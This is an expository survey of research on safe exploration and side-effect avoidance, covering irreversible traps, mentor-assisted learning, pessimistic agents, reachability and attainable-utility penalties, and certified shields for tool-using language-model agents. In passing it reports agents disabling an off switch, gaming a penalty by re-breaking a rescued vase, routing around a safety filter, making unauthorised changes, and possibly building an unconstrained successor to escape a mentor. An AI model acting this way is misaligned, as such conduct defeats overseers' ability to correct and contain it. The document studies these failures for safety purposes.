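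Most theory avoids traps by assumption. Some authors assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or reset it after each attempt, as in a game. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. An agent at the bottom of the shaft has no regret by that standard, since no policy could do better from there. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees across enough environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

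Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a general result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They consider agents that eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate, where "optimally" again means as well as possible from the agent's present position. They also assume that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever.

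An agent that must become optimal in every environment has to try every plan again and again. If it stopped trying some plan after a finite number of attempts, it could be in an environment that fits all its experience so far but would grant maximal reward forever after one more attempt. If any plan carries even a small constant risk of destroying the agent, repeating it enough times will destroy the agent. The only exception is if the agent loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation.

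One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not try it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal by not knowing.

An agent that weighs probabilities can reasonably leave such questions open. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns half a point, while another earns nothing until some unknown date and a full point afterwards. The agent gives even odds that this date will ever come. At the start, one try is worth making because it raises the expected value from 0.50 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, the chance that the second action will ever earn anything is only about 1 percent, and further tries would lower the expected value. The agent may then never discover the better action, so it gives up the guarantee of eventually acting optimally.

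### An adviser who stays out of traps

People often know which door is safe but find it hard to write down everything they know. Kosoy therefore lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. The adviser must never enter a trap and must take a best action with at least some small probability.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It takes an action only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser.

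In the two-door example, the list has two hypotheses, one in which only the left door is safe and one in which only the right door is. Under both, the adviser never opens the unsafe door. Neither door passes the test, so the agent delegates. The adviser opens the left door, which rules out the hypothesis that the right door is the safe one, and from then on the agent can open the left door unaided.

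An adviser who picks at random among the safe actions is good enough, because the agent can learn from rewards which safe action is best. When the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's upper bound on average regret falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations rises about tenfold. Some risk remains because the algorithm discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely, and it may occasionally discard the true one. The proof also requires a finite number of states, but an agent outside a laboratory may never see exactly the same state twice.

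### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that requirement. In each round $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is therefore

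$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

An agent's average payoff can be high even when it is unlikely to survive, because its chance of surviving every round is the product of its chances in each round. If an agent is perfectly safe in 990 rounds and has a 50% chance of surviving each of the other ten, its average payoff is 0.995, but its chance of surviving all 1,000 rounds is 1 in 1,024.

Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, along with the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes a payoff, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

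To use an answer more than once, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in $x$, then

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The advice given at $x'$ may thus add some risk at $x$, but at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

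Even this assumption is not enough in general. Suppose the situations are points between 0 and 1, split into 10,000 equal sections, and $L=1$. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the rest. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It chooses wrongly about 450,000 times at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is certain to survive.

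With a million sections, each would be so narrow that the similarity assumption would limit each mistake to a risk of 1 in two million. Even an agent that was always wrong would then survive with a probability of about 60 percent. The danger lies in between, when there are too many sections to ask about but each is wide enough for the risks to add up. Plaut and colleagues prove that in some such cases, the regret of any algorithm whose share of questions shrinks to zero approaches 1, the worst possible value, the longer it runs. In general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate will almost surely fail.

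The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a learnable rule. For example, a driver might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, and the agent can estimate that distance from a few of the driver's answers. Formally, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how well a class of rules can fit arbitrary patterns. The situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't pick them one by one. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, an adversary may choose the situations freely.

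### When to act and when to ask

The algorithm keeps a list of weighted candidate rules for the mentor's behaviour and a record of earlier requests for help. In every round it works as follows.

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor whatever the situation and lowers the weight of every candidate that predicted a different action.
2. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes which action that candidate proposes.
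3. It searches the record for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If that situation is close enough, it takes the action. If not, it asks, does what the mentor does and adds the answer to the record.

The third step compares only cases with the same action, because a nearby situation in which the mentor braked is no evidence that accelerating is safe. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. With $L=1$ and a maximum distance of 0.001, thirty mistakes add at most 3 percent to the total risk.

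The total risk can shrink as the number of rounds grows because the agent applies stricter standards when it plans a longer run. When a single number describes the situation, a later version of the algorithm requires a precedent within 0.01 of that number for a run of 10,000 rounds, and within 0.001 for a run of a million.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents that version. In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor are evaluated on the same sequence of situations, and the agent's only goal is to survive. In the 2025 model, actions determine which states follow, some changes are permanent, and the agent must also earn reward. The mentor and the agent start from the same state, then follow separate paths. If the mentor goes through the safe door and earns a point per step while the agent falls down the shaft,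 the agent's regret grows at every step from then on.

The proof reuses the earlier result by treating any step that might divert the agent from the mentor's course as a potential catastrophe. After a diversion, the agent can lose at most one point for each of the $T$ steps. If the total risk of diversion is $R$, the expected loss is at most about $TR$, or $R$ per step, and $R$ shrinks as $T$ grows. Under the same learnability and similarity conditions, the agent scores nearly as much per step as the mentor and asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds. It never needs a reset, and the number of possible states can be infinite.

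### Agents that plan for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier method that does not require a measure of similarity. The agent holds a large collection of models of the world and updates its belief in each as evidence arrives. It adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until the set covers a chosen share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95 percent. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across the models in this set is highest.

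When the agent faces the two doors, its plausible models include one in which the left door is fatal and one in which the right door is. Either choice earns nothing in the worst case, so the agent defers to its mentor. It also defers, with some randomness, when it estimates that the mentor could earn clearly more than its own plan would in the worst case.

The safety proof does not need a definition of catastrophe. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, and consider a rival model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before $E$ can distinguish the two, so the rival's weight remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's weight. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the rival in the plausible set, the agent sees nothing to gain from causing $E$. Cohen and Hutter show that the probability that the agent is ever the first to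 cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is its initial belief in the true model. If that belief is 1 percent and the rival has a thousandth of it, keeping the probability below 1 percent takes a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. A period of training under the mentor's control would raise the belief in the true model and allow a lower $\beta$.

The agent avoids what is new, but it does more than copy its mentor. When the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads gives twice as much reward, the agent comes to favour heads. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never defers to the mentor. But Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent, and a computer could carry out its calculations only with very simple models.

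*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar guarantee with a simpler construction. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall to $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, it has little left to gain but believes it could still lose a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value of the agent's best plan drops to $-1$ or below. With $L=999$, a predicted 0.2 percent chance that every reward from then on will be $-999$ is enough for the mentor to take over.

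The guarantee covers only events with a short description. Each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event doubles the required $L$, so 20 more bits require an $L$ about a million times larger. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids useful achievements that none of its mentors could reach. Ebtekar and Cohen also mention that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original could be powerless to stop the successor.

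This agent is not computable either, so any real version would have to approximate it. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) finds that an approximation makes the same decision about whether to defer if the true value is further from the threshold than a margin that grows with $L$. With $L=999$, an error of 0.1 percent in the predicted probabilities of future events is enough to use up a margin of one point. A more cautious setting therefore requires more accurate predictions, but dangerous histories may be rare in training, so a learned predictor would have little data on them.

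### A safe set that grows by advice

None of these agents has a map of the unviable region. Those of Plaut and colleagues have a set of precedents instead. If $M$ is the record of pairs $(x',y)$, where the mentor took action $y$ in situation $x'$, the permitted set is

$$S=\{(x,y): \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon \text{ for some } (x',y)\in M\}.$$

Unlike the list in repeated deletion, $S$ starts empty, and each request for help in an unfamiliar situation adds a small neighbourhood to it. If the process stops early, $S$ is therefore missing some safe states, whereas the list would still contain doomed ones. The agent cannot tell a harmless situation that nobody has asked about from a deadly one.

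But unlike the partial kernels an engineer can rely on, $S$ does not guarantee that the agent can stay inside it, because a permitted action may lead to a situation without precedent. The agent is then safe only if a mentor is available to answer, so the safe set depends on the mentor for as long as the set has gaps.

When each situation has many dimensions (the numbers that describe it), the learner needs many answers to fill the gaps. In the 2025 result, the upper limit on the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The table leaves out constant factors.

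| Dimensions | Share of rounds with a question, a million rounds | Share, a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

These are worst-case upper limits, and a collection of the mentor's past decisions could lower them considerably. Still, the theorem allows an agent with a hundred relevant variables to ask the mentor in most rounds of any realistic run.

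### Mentors, similarity and time to ask

Plaut's guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent that does as badly as a careless mentor has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if they can't find a mentor who is almost always safe.

Such a mentor does not have to recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter note that people may never stumble into a complicated disaster themselves, yet fail to notice when someone else takes the first steps towards one. Acting therefore demands less of the mentor than vetoing the agent's actions. But Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor who takes over inherits the consequences of what the agent has already done, so even the best rower in the world goes over the waterfall if the handover comes at position 2.

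Similarity is harder to guarantee. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would treat a safe case and a dangerous one as similar. The algorithm needs exact distances between situations under some description that tracks danger, though it doesn't need to know how to describe the situations in full. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

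In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested how well an agent can notice unfamiliarity. They trained it on a computer game in which a coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent had learned to run right and often jumped over the coin. Letting it ask an expert whenever it was unsure of its next action improved its results, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that asked at random moments did better still.

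The team then trained a separate helper, with access to the new levels, to decide when the agent should ask. When the helper received the screen image, it had the agent ask in 11.4 percent of the steps where the coin was visible and in none of the others. When it received only the agent's internal description of the scene, it had the agent ask more often when no coin was visible. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's description did not include the coin. No distance computed from such a description can show that the coin has moved, just as the robot's ordinary camera could not show that its wax was overheating.

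Today's language models also have trouble deciding when to ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents completed 75 to 89 percent of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to notice that something was missing and decide whether to ask for it. Training one model on the quality of its questions improved its performance, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. Models can also ask too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask more when they are less confident but respond only weakly to how accurate the expert is. A small penalty for asking made seven models ask slightly more often, even when the prompt stated the score they could expect from asking. Mistakes in these tests only lost points, so the results don't show how models would behave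 if an error were fatal.

The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before anything changes. Asking, like refusing, is safe only when the agent can safely wait, so it may have to recognise an unfamiliar situation before reaching it. An agent driving a car at 25 metres per second, with a supervisor who needs eight seconds to respond, must ask about an obstacle while it is still at least 200 metres away.

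## Gridworld agents penalised for closing off options

The learners in the last two sections found out what was dangerous from staged failures or from a mentor. Between 2012 and 2020, several research groups looked for a rule that needed neither. An agent with a model of its world can work out that an action permanently closes off options, even if nobody has told it which options matter. The researchers tested this idea mostly in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares.

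In one gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box but not pull it. It earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses a point for every step. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a route two steps longer, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which tested language-model agents on the same grid, gives the scores as 45 points for the short route and 43 for the longer one.

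The designers also keep a hidden score, which subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The short route is worth only 35 by that score, but an agent that learns from the visible points takes it anyway. The researchers wanted a rule that would make the agent take the detour, without any mention of boxes or corners in the rule.

### The ability to return

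Skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this habit into a constraint. If someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, it must be able to get back to its home state $x_0$ with at least a chosen probability:

$$\max_{\text{return policies}}\Pr(\text{the agent gets from } x_T \text{ to } x_0)\ge\delta.$$

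An agent may be unable to return reliably even when a way back exists. If it has no idea which of two paths leads home and which is a trap, it is in the same position as the agent at the two doors in the previous section, and no policy gets it back with a probability above 50 percent. The viability kernel requires only that some policy exist, so it is too permissive for an agent that is unsure which world it is in.

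Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that safety is a property of policies, not of sets of states, because it can depend on how often the agent visits a state. Suppose each crossing of a frozen river carries a 10 percent risk of falling in, and the agent must get home with at least 80 percent probability. Going over and back leaves an 81 percent chance of survival, but a third crossing would lower it to 73 percent, so the agent can safely leave the home bank once but not twice. A forbidden region can still be defined if the state includes the number of crossings so far, just as it had to include the date in the climate problem.

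Deciding whether any policy meets the constraint is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check, and can handle grids of up to 50 by 100 squares.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to perform a task and another to return the agent to its starting state. If the estimated chance of returning after a proposed action is too low, the second policy cancels the action and takes over. The permitted states are thus a learned estimate of the capture basin of the start, and they grow as the second policy improves. In a small gridworld, raising the required chance of returning from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual rescues by 78 percent. A simulated robot that pushed a puck earned the same reward as under ordinary training with half as many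 rescues. A simulated runner near a cliff needed about a tenth as many rescues as under ordinary training and ended with more reward.

A state from which the agent can return may still be dangerous. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover explored the ground around a crater. A version that checked only whether it could return ruled out no places, because its model contained a path between every pair of places. A version that checked only whether each place was safe soon got stuck in a place with no safe path onwards. The version that checked both explored more than 80 percent of the ground it could safely reach.

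As a general rule for agents, though, returnability forbids too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs. The rule would also forbid the boat's harmless move from position 4 to position 3. It would even forbid the detour in the box world. The agent can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can never restore the exact starting state. A strict ban would therefore keep it from reaching the goal.

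Replacing the ban with a penalty for making the starting state unreachable creates a different problem. Every irreversible act incurs the full penalty, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. In the box world, the agent incurs the full penalty on either route, so it takes the shorter one.

### Counting the states that an action closes off

Krakovna and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a count. Let $R(x;y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives less credit for longer journeys. If $x$ is the present state and $x'$ is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, the relative reachability penalty is

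$$d(x;x')=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{y\in X}\max\{R(x';y)-R(x;y),\,0\},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of access across all states. The agent maximises its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty, so it can still break eggs if the omelette is worth enough.

In a room of three by three squares, the box can be on any of nine squares and the agent on any of the other eight, which makes 72 states. With the box in the centre, the agent can walk around it and push it to any side. Once the box is against a wall, the agent can't get behind it and can only slide it along the wall into a corner, where the agent can no longer move it.

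| Position of the box | Squares the box can still occupy | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of a side | 3 | 24 | 48/72 = 0.67 | 1 |
| Corner | 1 | 8 | 64/72 = 0.89 | 1 |

The wall and the corner have the same entry in the last column but different counts. In the original box world, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the detour and scored close to the maximum. Agents penalised for losing the way back pushed the box into the corner.

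The exact method compares every pair of states, which means 5,184 pairs even in this small room. Krakovna and colleagues conceded that it was impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured changes in what the agent could achieve. They called their method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers choose a few auxiliary reward functions, each of which stands for some other goal the agent might have had. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(x,u)$, the most reward it could collect under goal $i$ if it first took action $u$ in state $x$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, its reward becomes

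$$R_{\text{AUP}}(x,u)=R(x,u)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(x,u)-Q_i(x,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(x,\varnothing)}.$$

The designers used $\lambda$ to set how cautious the agent was. In these gridworlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and left the agent unable to earn reward under any other goal.

The auxiliary goals were random numbers assigned to states, so they contained no information about boxes or people. Five such goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. Turner and colleagues think this works because the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Breaking a vase, for instance, hinders every plan that involves the vase, including plans nobody has listed.

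The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. If only losses counted, the agent could disable its off switch without penalty. In a test with an off switch, the AUP agent left it alone, while a version penalised only for losses disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

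### What counts as doing nothing

Both penalties compare the current state with a state in which the agent has not acted. The researchers tried three versions of that comparison, and each led to a different mistake.

The simplest version uses the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish moves towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so agents with either penalty took it off the belt, although this had nothing to do with their task. An agent that protects every option in this way blocks what other people are doing.

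The second version measures side effects against what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would then have eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test, the belt carried a vase that would fall off the end and break, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, the rescue counted as a side effect. Many of the agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break.

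The third version, the stepwise baseline, is what would happen if the agent did nothing for just the latest step. Each change then counts only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. With this baseline, relative reachability and AUP both did well in the box, sushi and vase tests. Turner and colleagues found that AUP with the stepwise baseline and a perfect model of the world passed all five of their tests, while relative reachability with the second baseline failed the vase and off-switch tests. They expected relative reachability to pass those too if it used the stepwise baseline and also counted gains.

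The stepwise baseline fails when harm is delayed. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the second baseline, which uses a world without the agent for comparison, where the vase is still intact.

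That baseline led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both restore what would have happened without the agent. Closing the door is considerate and returning the vase is absurd only because people prefer vases whole, and neither penalty includes that preference.

The 2020 method rewarded the agent for keeping random future tasks possible, but only tasks that would have been possible without the agent. In its exact form, it caused no side effects in the vase and box worlds or in a game with two coins and two boxes, and it did not interfere with the sushi. A reward for being able to return to the starting state worked only with the vase. Collecting a coin in the coin game was already irreversible, so an agent with this reward went on to trap both boxes needlessly. A game with three coins and three boxes was too large for the exact method,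 but a neural network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per game, compared with 3 for an agent without any such reward.

All these comparisons also need a sensible default action. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalised for it. Doing nothing is a good default only where it is safe. "Follow the road" would be a better default for the car, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

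### A game with billions of states

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test and called side effects a "large and unsolved problem". Its world follows Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It should leave green patterns alone, but its reward function has no term for them.

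In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP there with just one auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network on random play to compress the agent's view of the world into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large.

| Task | Side effects, compared with an ordinary agent | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
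| Building patterns | 28% | higher |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty on every difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks, where nothing changed unless the agent acted. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. The AUP agent stopped moving when its penalty was too large, and adding more auxiliary goals made its results worse for reasons that Turner and colleagues could not explain.

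They also proved that AUP penalises easily reversible changes only lightly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, its ability to pursue any goal differs between them by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. With the value they used, 0.97, and five steps, the difference is at most 4.7 out of a possible 33. The bound works in one direction only. An irreversible change may still go unpenalised if it doesn't affect the auxiliary goals, so a single random goal can reduce side effects on average but can't guarantee that the agent avoids a particular one.

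### Since 2025

Later researchers have kept much of this approach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline. *Learning to Undo* (2025) penalises actions in proportion to their estimated irreversibility and sends the agent back a step when the result is much worse than expected. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of evaluators and adjust the penalty's weight as harms occur, but people must still choose a default action.

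*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests how reliable learned estimates of reversibility are. A simulated agent must get past an expanding trap in a world whose irreversibility the researchers vary from 0 to 1. At 0.25, a shield based on these estimates cut the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63 percent to zero and doubled the success rate to 50 percent. At 0.5, it cut the trapped share from 85 to 21 percent, but no agent reached the goal. At 0.75, it hardly helped, reducing the trapped share from 89 to 88 percent. A shield with perfect information avoided the trap at every setting, so safe behaviour was possible even where the learned shield failed.

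A penalty can also dominate the agent's behaviour. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained on a penalty with no reward for the task learned to do nothing and never succeeded.

Researchers now also study language-model agents. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), for example, attaches reversibility labels to tool calls. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* adds a database migration as a realistic counterpart to the box world, with instructions that never mention safety or the hidden penalty. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests cases where just reading something removes an option the agent needs later. A penalty only on actions that change files would miss these cases.

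*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines damage as any change the user did not authorise, whether or not it closes off options. Across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models, such damage occurred in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs where the agent achieved its goal. Under this definition, an agent may permanently delete a file if the user asked it to, but may not make an unauthorised change, even one that is easy to reverse.

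### From irreversible to catastrophic

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, which leads to strange results when there are many things to break. Suppose a room contains a hundred vases and the state records which of them are broken. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The penalty, measured against a world where the agent never acted, is 0.5 after one vase, 0.75 after two and almost 1 after all hundred, so breaking one vase is penalised about half as much as breaking them all. If the state also records a one-way switch that nobody cares about, flipping it carries the same penalty as breaking the first vase.

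The count disagrees with the designers even about the box. Their hidden score makes a corner twice as bad as a wall, whereas in the three-by-three room the corner is only a third worse. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state $y$ a weight $w_y$, perhaps learned from human feedback:

$$d_w(x;x')=\sum_{y\in X} w_y\,\max\{R(x';y)-R(x;y),\,0\}.$$

The formula can treat the viability kernel as a single destination, give it all the weight and ignore how long the agent takes to reach it. In a deterministic world, the penalty is then 1 if the agent has entered the unrecoverable region when doing nothing would have kept it out, and 0 otherwise. But these weights depend on the kernel, and finding the kernel requires first choosing an acceptable set, which is the choice the count was meant to avoid.

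Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, start from people's preferences instead. They compare the agent's expected result with two reference values: the value of a world where nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a random sequence of states. A result below the first value is detrimental, and it is more catastrophic the closer it falls to the second, because the agent has undone more of what people have built up. If the two values are 1,000 and 0, a broken vase that lowers the result to 999.9 is detrimental but hardly catastrophic, while a fall to 100 means the agent has undone nine-tenths of what people have built up.

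This definition does not treat irreversibility separately, so a long, severe but temporary loss can count as worse than a small permanent one. Averaging over outcomes can also make a rare disaster look no worse than a minor loss. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of falling to 0 gives an expected result of 999.9, the same as the certain loss of the vase. People who consider that risk much worse than a broken vase would need to limit its probability separately.

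*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) leaves these choices to a contract. The parties list the parts of the world that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases and legal commitments, and agree on a default action that counts as doing nothing. A change doesn't count as a side effect if the agent can undo it within an agreed time and cost. Fixing the default in advance prevents an operator from later picking whichever one makes its agent's actions look least harmful.

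## A file-system agent with a certified boundary

The penalties in the previous section discourage irreversible actions but don't limit the probability of disaster. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) study language-model agents that act through tool calls, such as requests to read, change or delete a file. They put a shield between the agent and its files and prove an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm during a task, whichever agent is used. This is the most direct attempt so far to give such agents a forbidden region.

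*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of earlier methods and found no system with a formal safety guarantee for a whole task. In one of those studies, a filter blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly.

### From a transcript to four facts

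A language model chooses each call based on a transcript of every prompt, call and reply so far. Transcripts can grow without limit, so no computer could check them all. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses. In their file-system test, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write files, whether it has confirmation for its task, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. These four facts give 16 possible states, and with six possible actions in each, there are 96 state-action pairs.

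Anything that affects the outcome of a call must appear in the state or the action. If deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database counted as the same action in the same state, the shield would have to permit both or forbid both.

The engineer also marks the states in which a harmful call has gone through as unsafe. In the model, no action leads out of these states, even if someone has a backup. The two candidate definitions of catastrophe therefore coincide, as they always do when failure is permanent.

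The action HALT hands control to a person and ends the task. Baheri and Wei assume that halting is possible and safe in every state where no harm has occurred. All those states are then in the viability kernel, and the unviable region is just the failure set. Mapping the unviable region would add nothing to the definition of failure, so the shield restricts actions instead. For each state $x$, it has a list $U(x)$ of permitted actions, which always includes HALT. If the agent proposes an action that isn't on the list, the surrounding software can end the task, or block the action and ask for another.

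### The worst agent that obeys the shield

Let $r_k(x)$ be the highest probability with which any agent that obeys the shield can cause harm within $k$ calls, starting from $x$. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a halt. In all other states, $r_0(x)=0$ and

$$r_k(x)=\max_{u\in U(x)}\;\sum_{y} r_{k-1}(y)\,P(y\mid x,u),$$

where $P(y\mid x,u)$ is the probability that action $u$ leads from $x$ to $y$. The certificate for a task of $T$ calls is a limit on $r_T$ at the starting state.

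The safety value function for robots assumed the best policy from each state, whereas this formula assumes the worst. In Aubin's terms, it tests for invariance instead of viability. The result therefore holds for an agent that is confused, hijacked or trying to do harm, and a company can replace the agent's language model without repeating the calculation.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also reduces an agent's situation to yes-or-no facts, but it uses recorded runs to learn how one particular agent behaves. It intervenes when that agent's predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. In household tasks, its strictest setting cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6 to 2.6 percent, but also cut completed tasks from 59.4 to 10.4 percent. Predictions learned from one agent may not hold for another.

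A guarantee that holds for every agent must account for repeated calls. If a call has a 2 percent chance of causing harm and otherwise changes nothing, a shield with a 5 percent limit must forbid it entirely, because an agent could make the call ten times and exceed the limit. If the facts included a count of such calls, like the count of river crossings in the previous section, the shield could permit two calls.

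### Learning the probabilities from logs

Nobody knows the probabilities $P$, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of an agent at work. For each pair of a state and an action, they consider every probability distribution over the possible outcomes that is close enough to the recorded frequencies. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and it may be at most

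$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^{m}-2)\,R}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded uses, $m$ the number of possible outcomes (at least two), $R$ the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the true distribution falls outside the permitted distance for any pair. If $\mathcal C_{x,u}$ is the resulting set of distributions, the recursion becomes

$$\bar r_k(x)=\max_{u\in U(x)}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal C_{x,u}}\;\sum_{y}\bar r_{k-1}(y)\,q(y).$$

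With probability at least $1-\delta$, $\bar r_T$ is an upper bound on the risk from every agent that obeys the shield.

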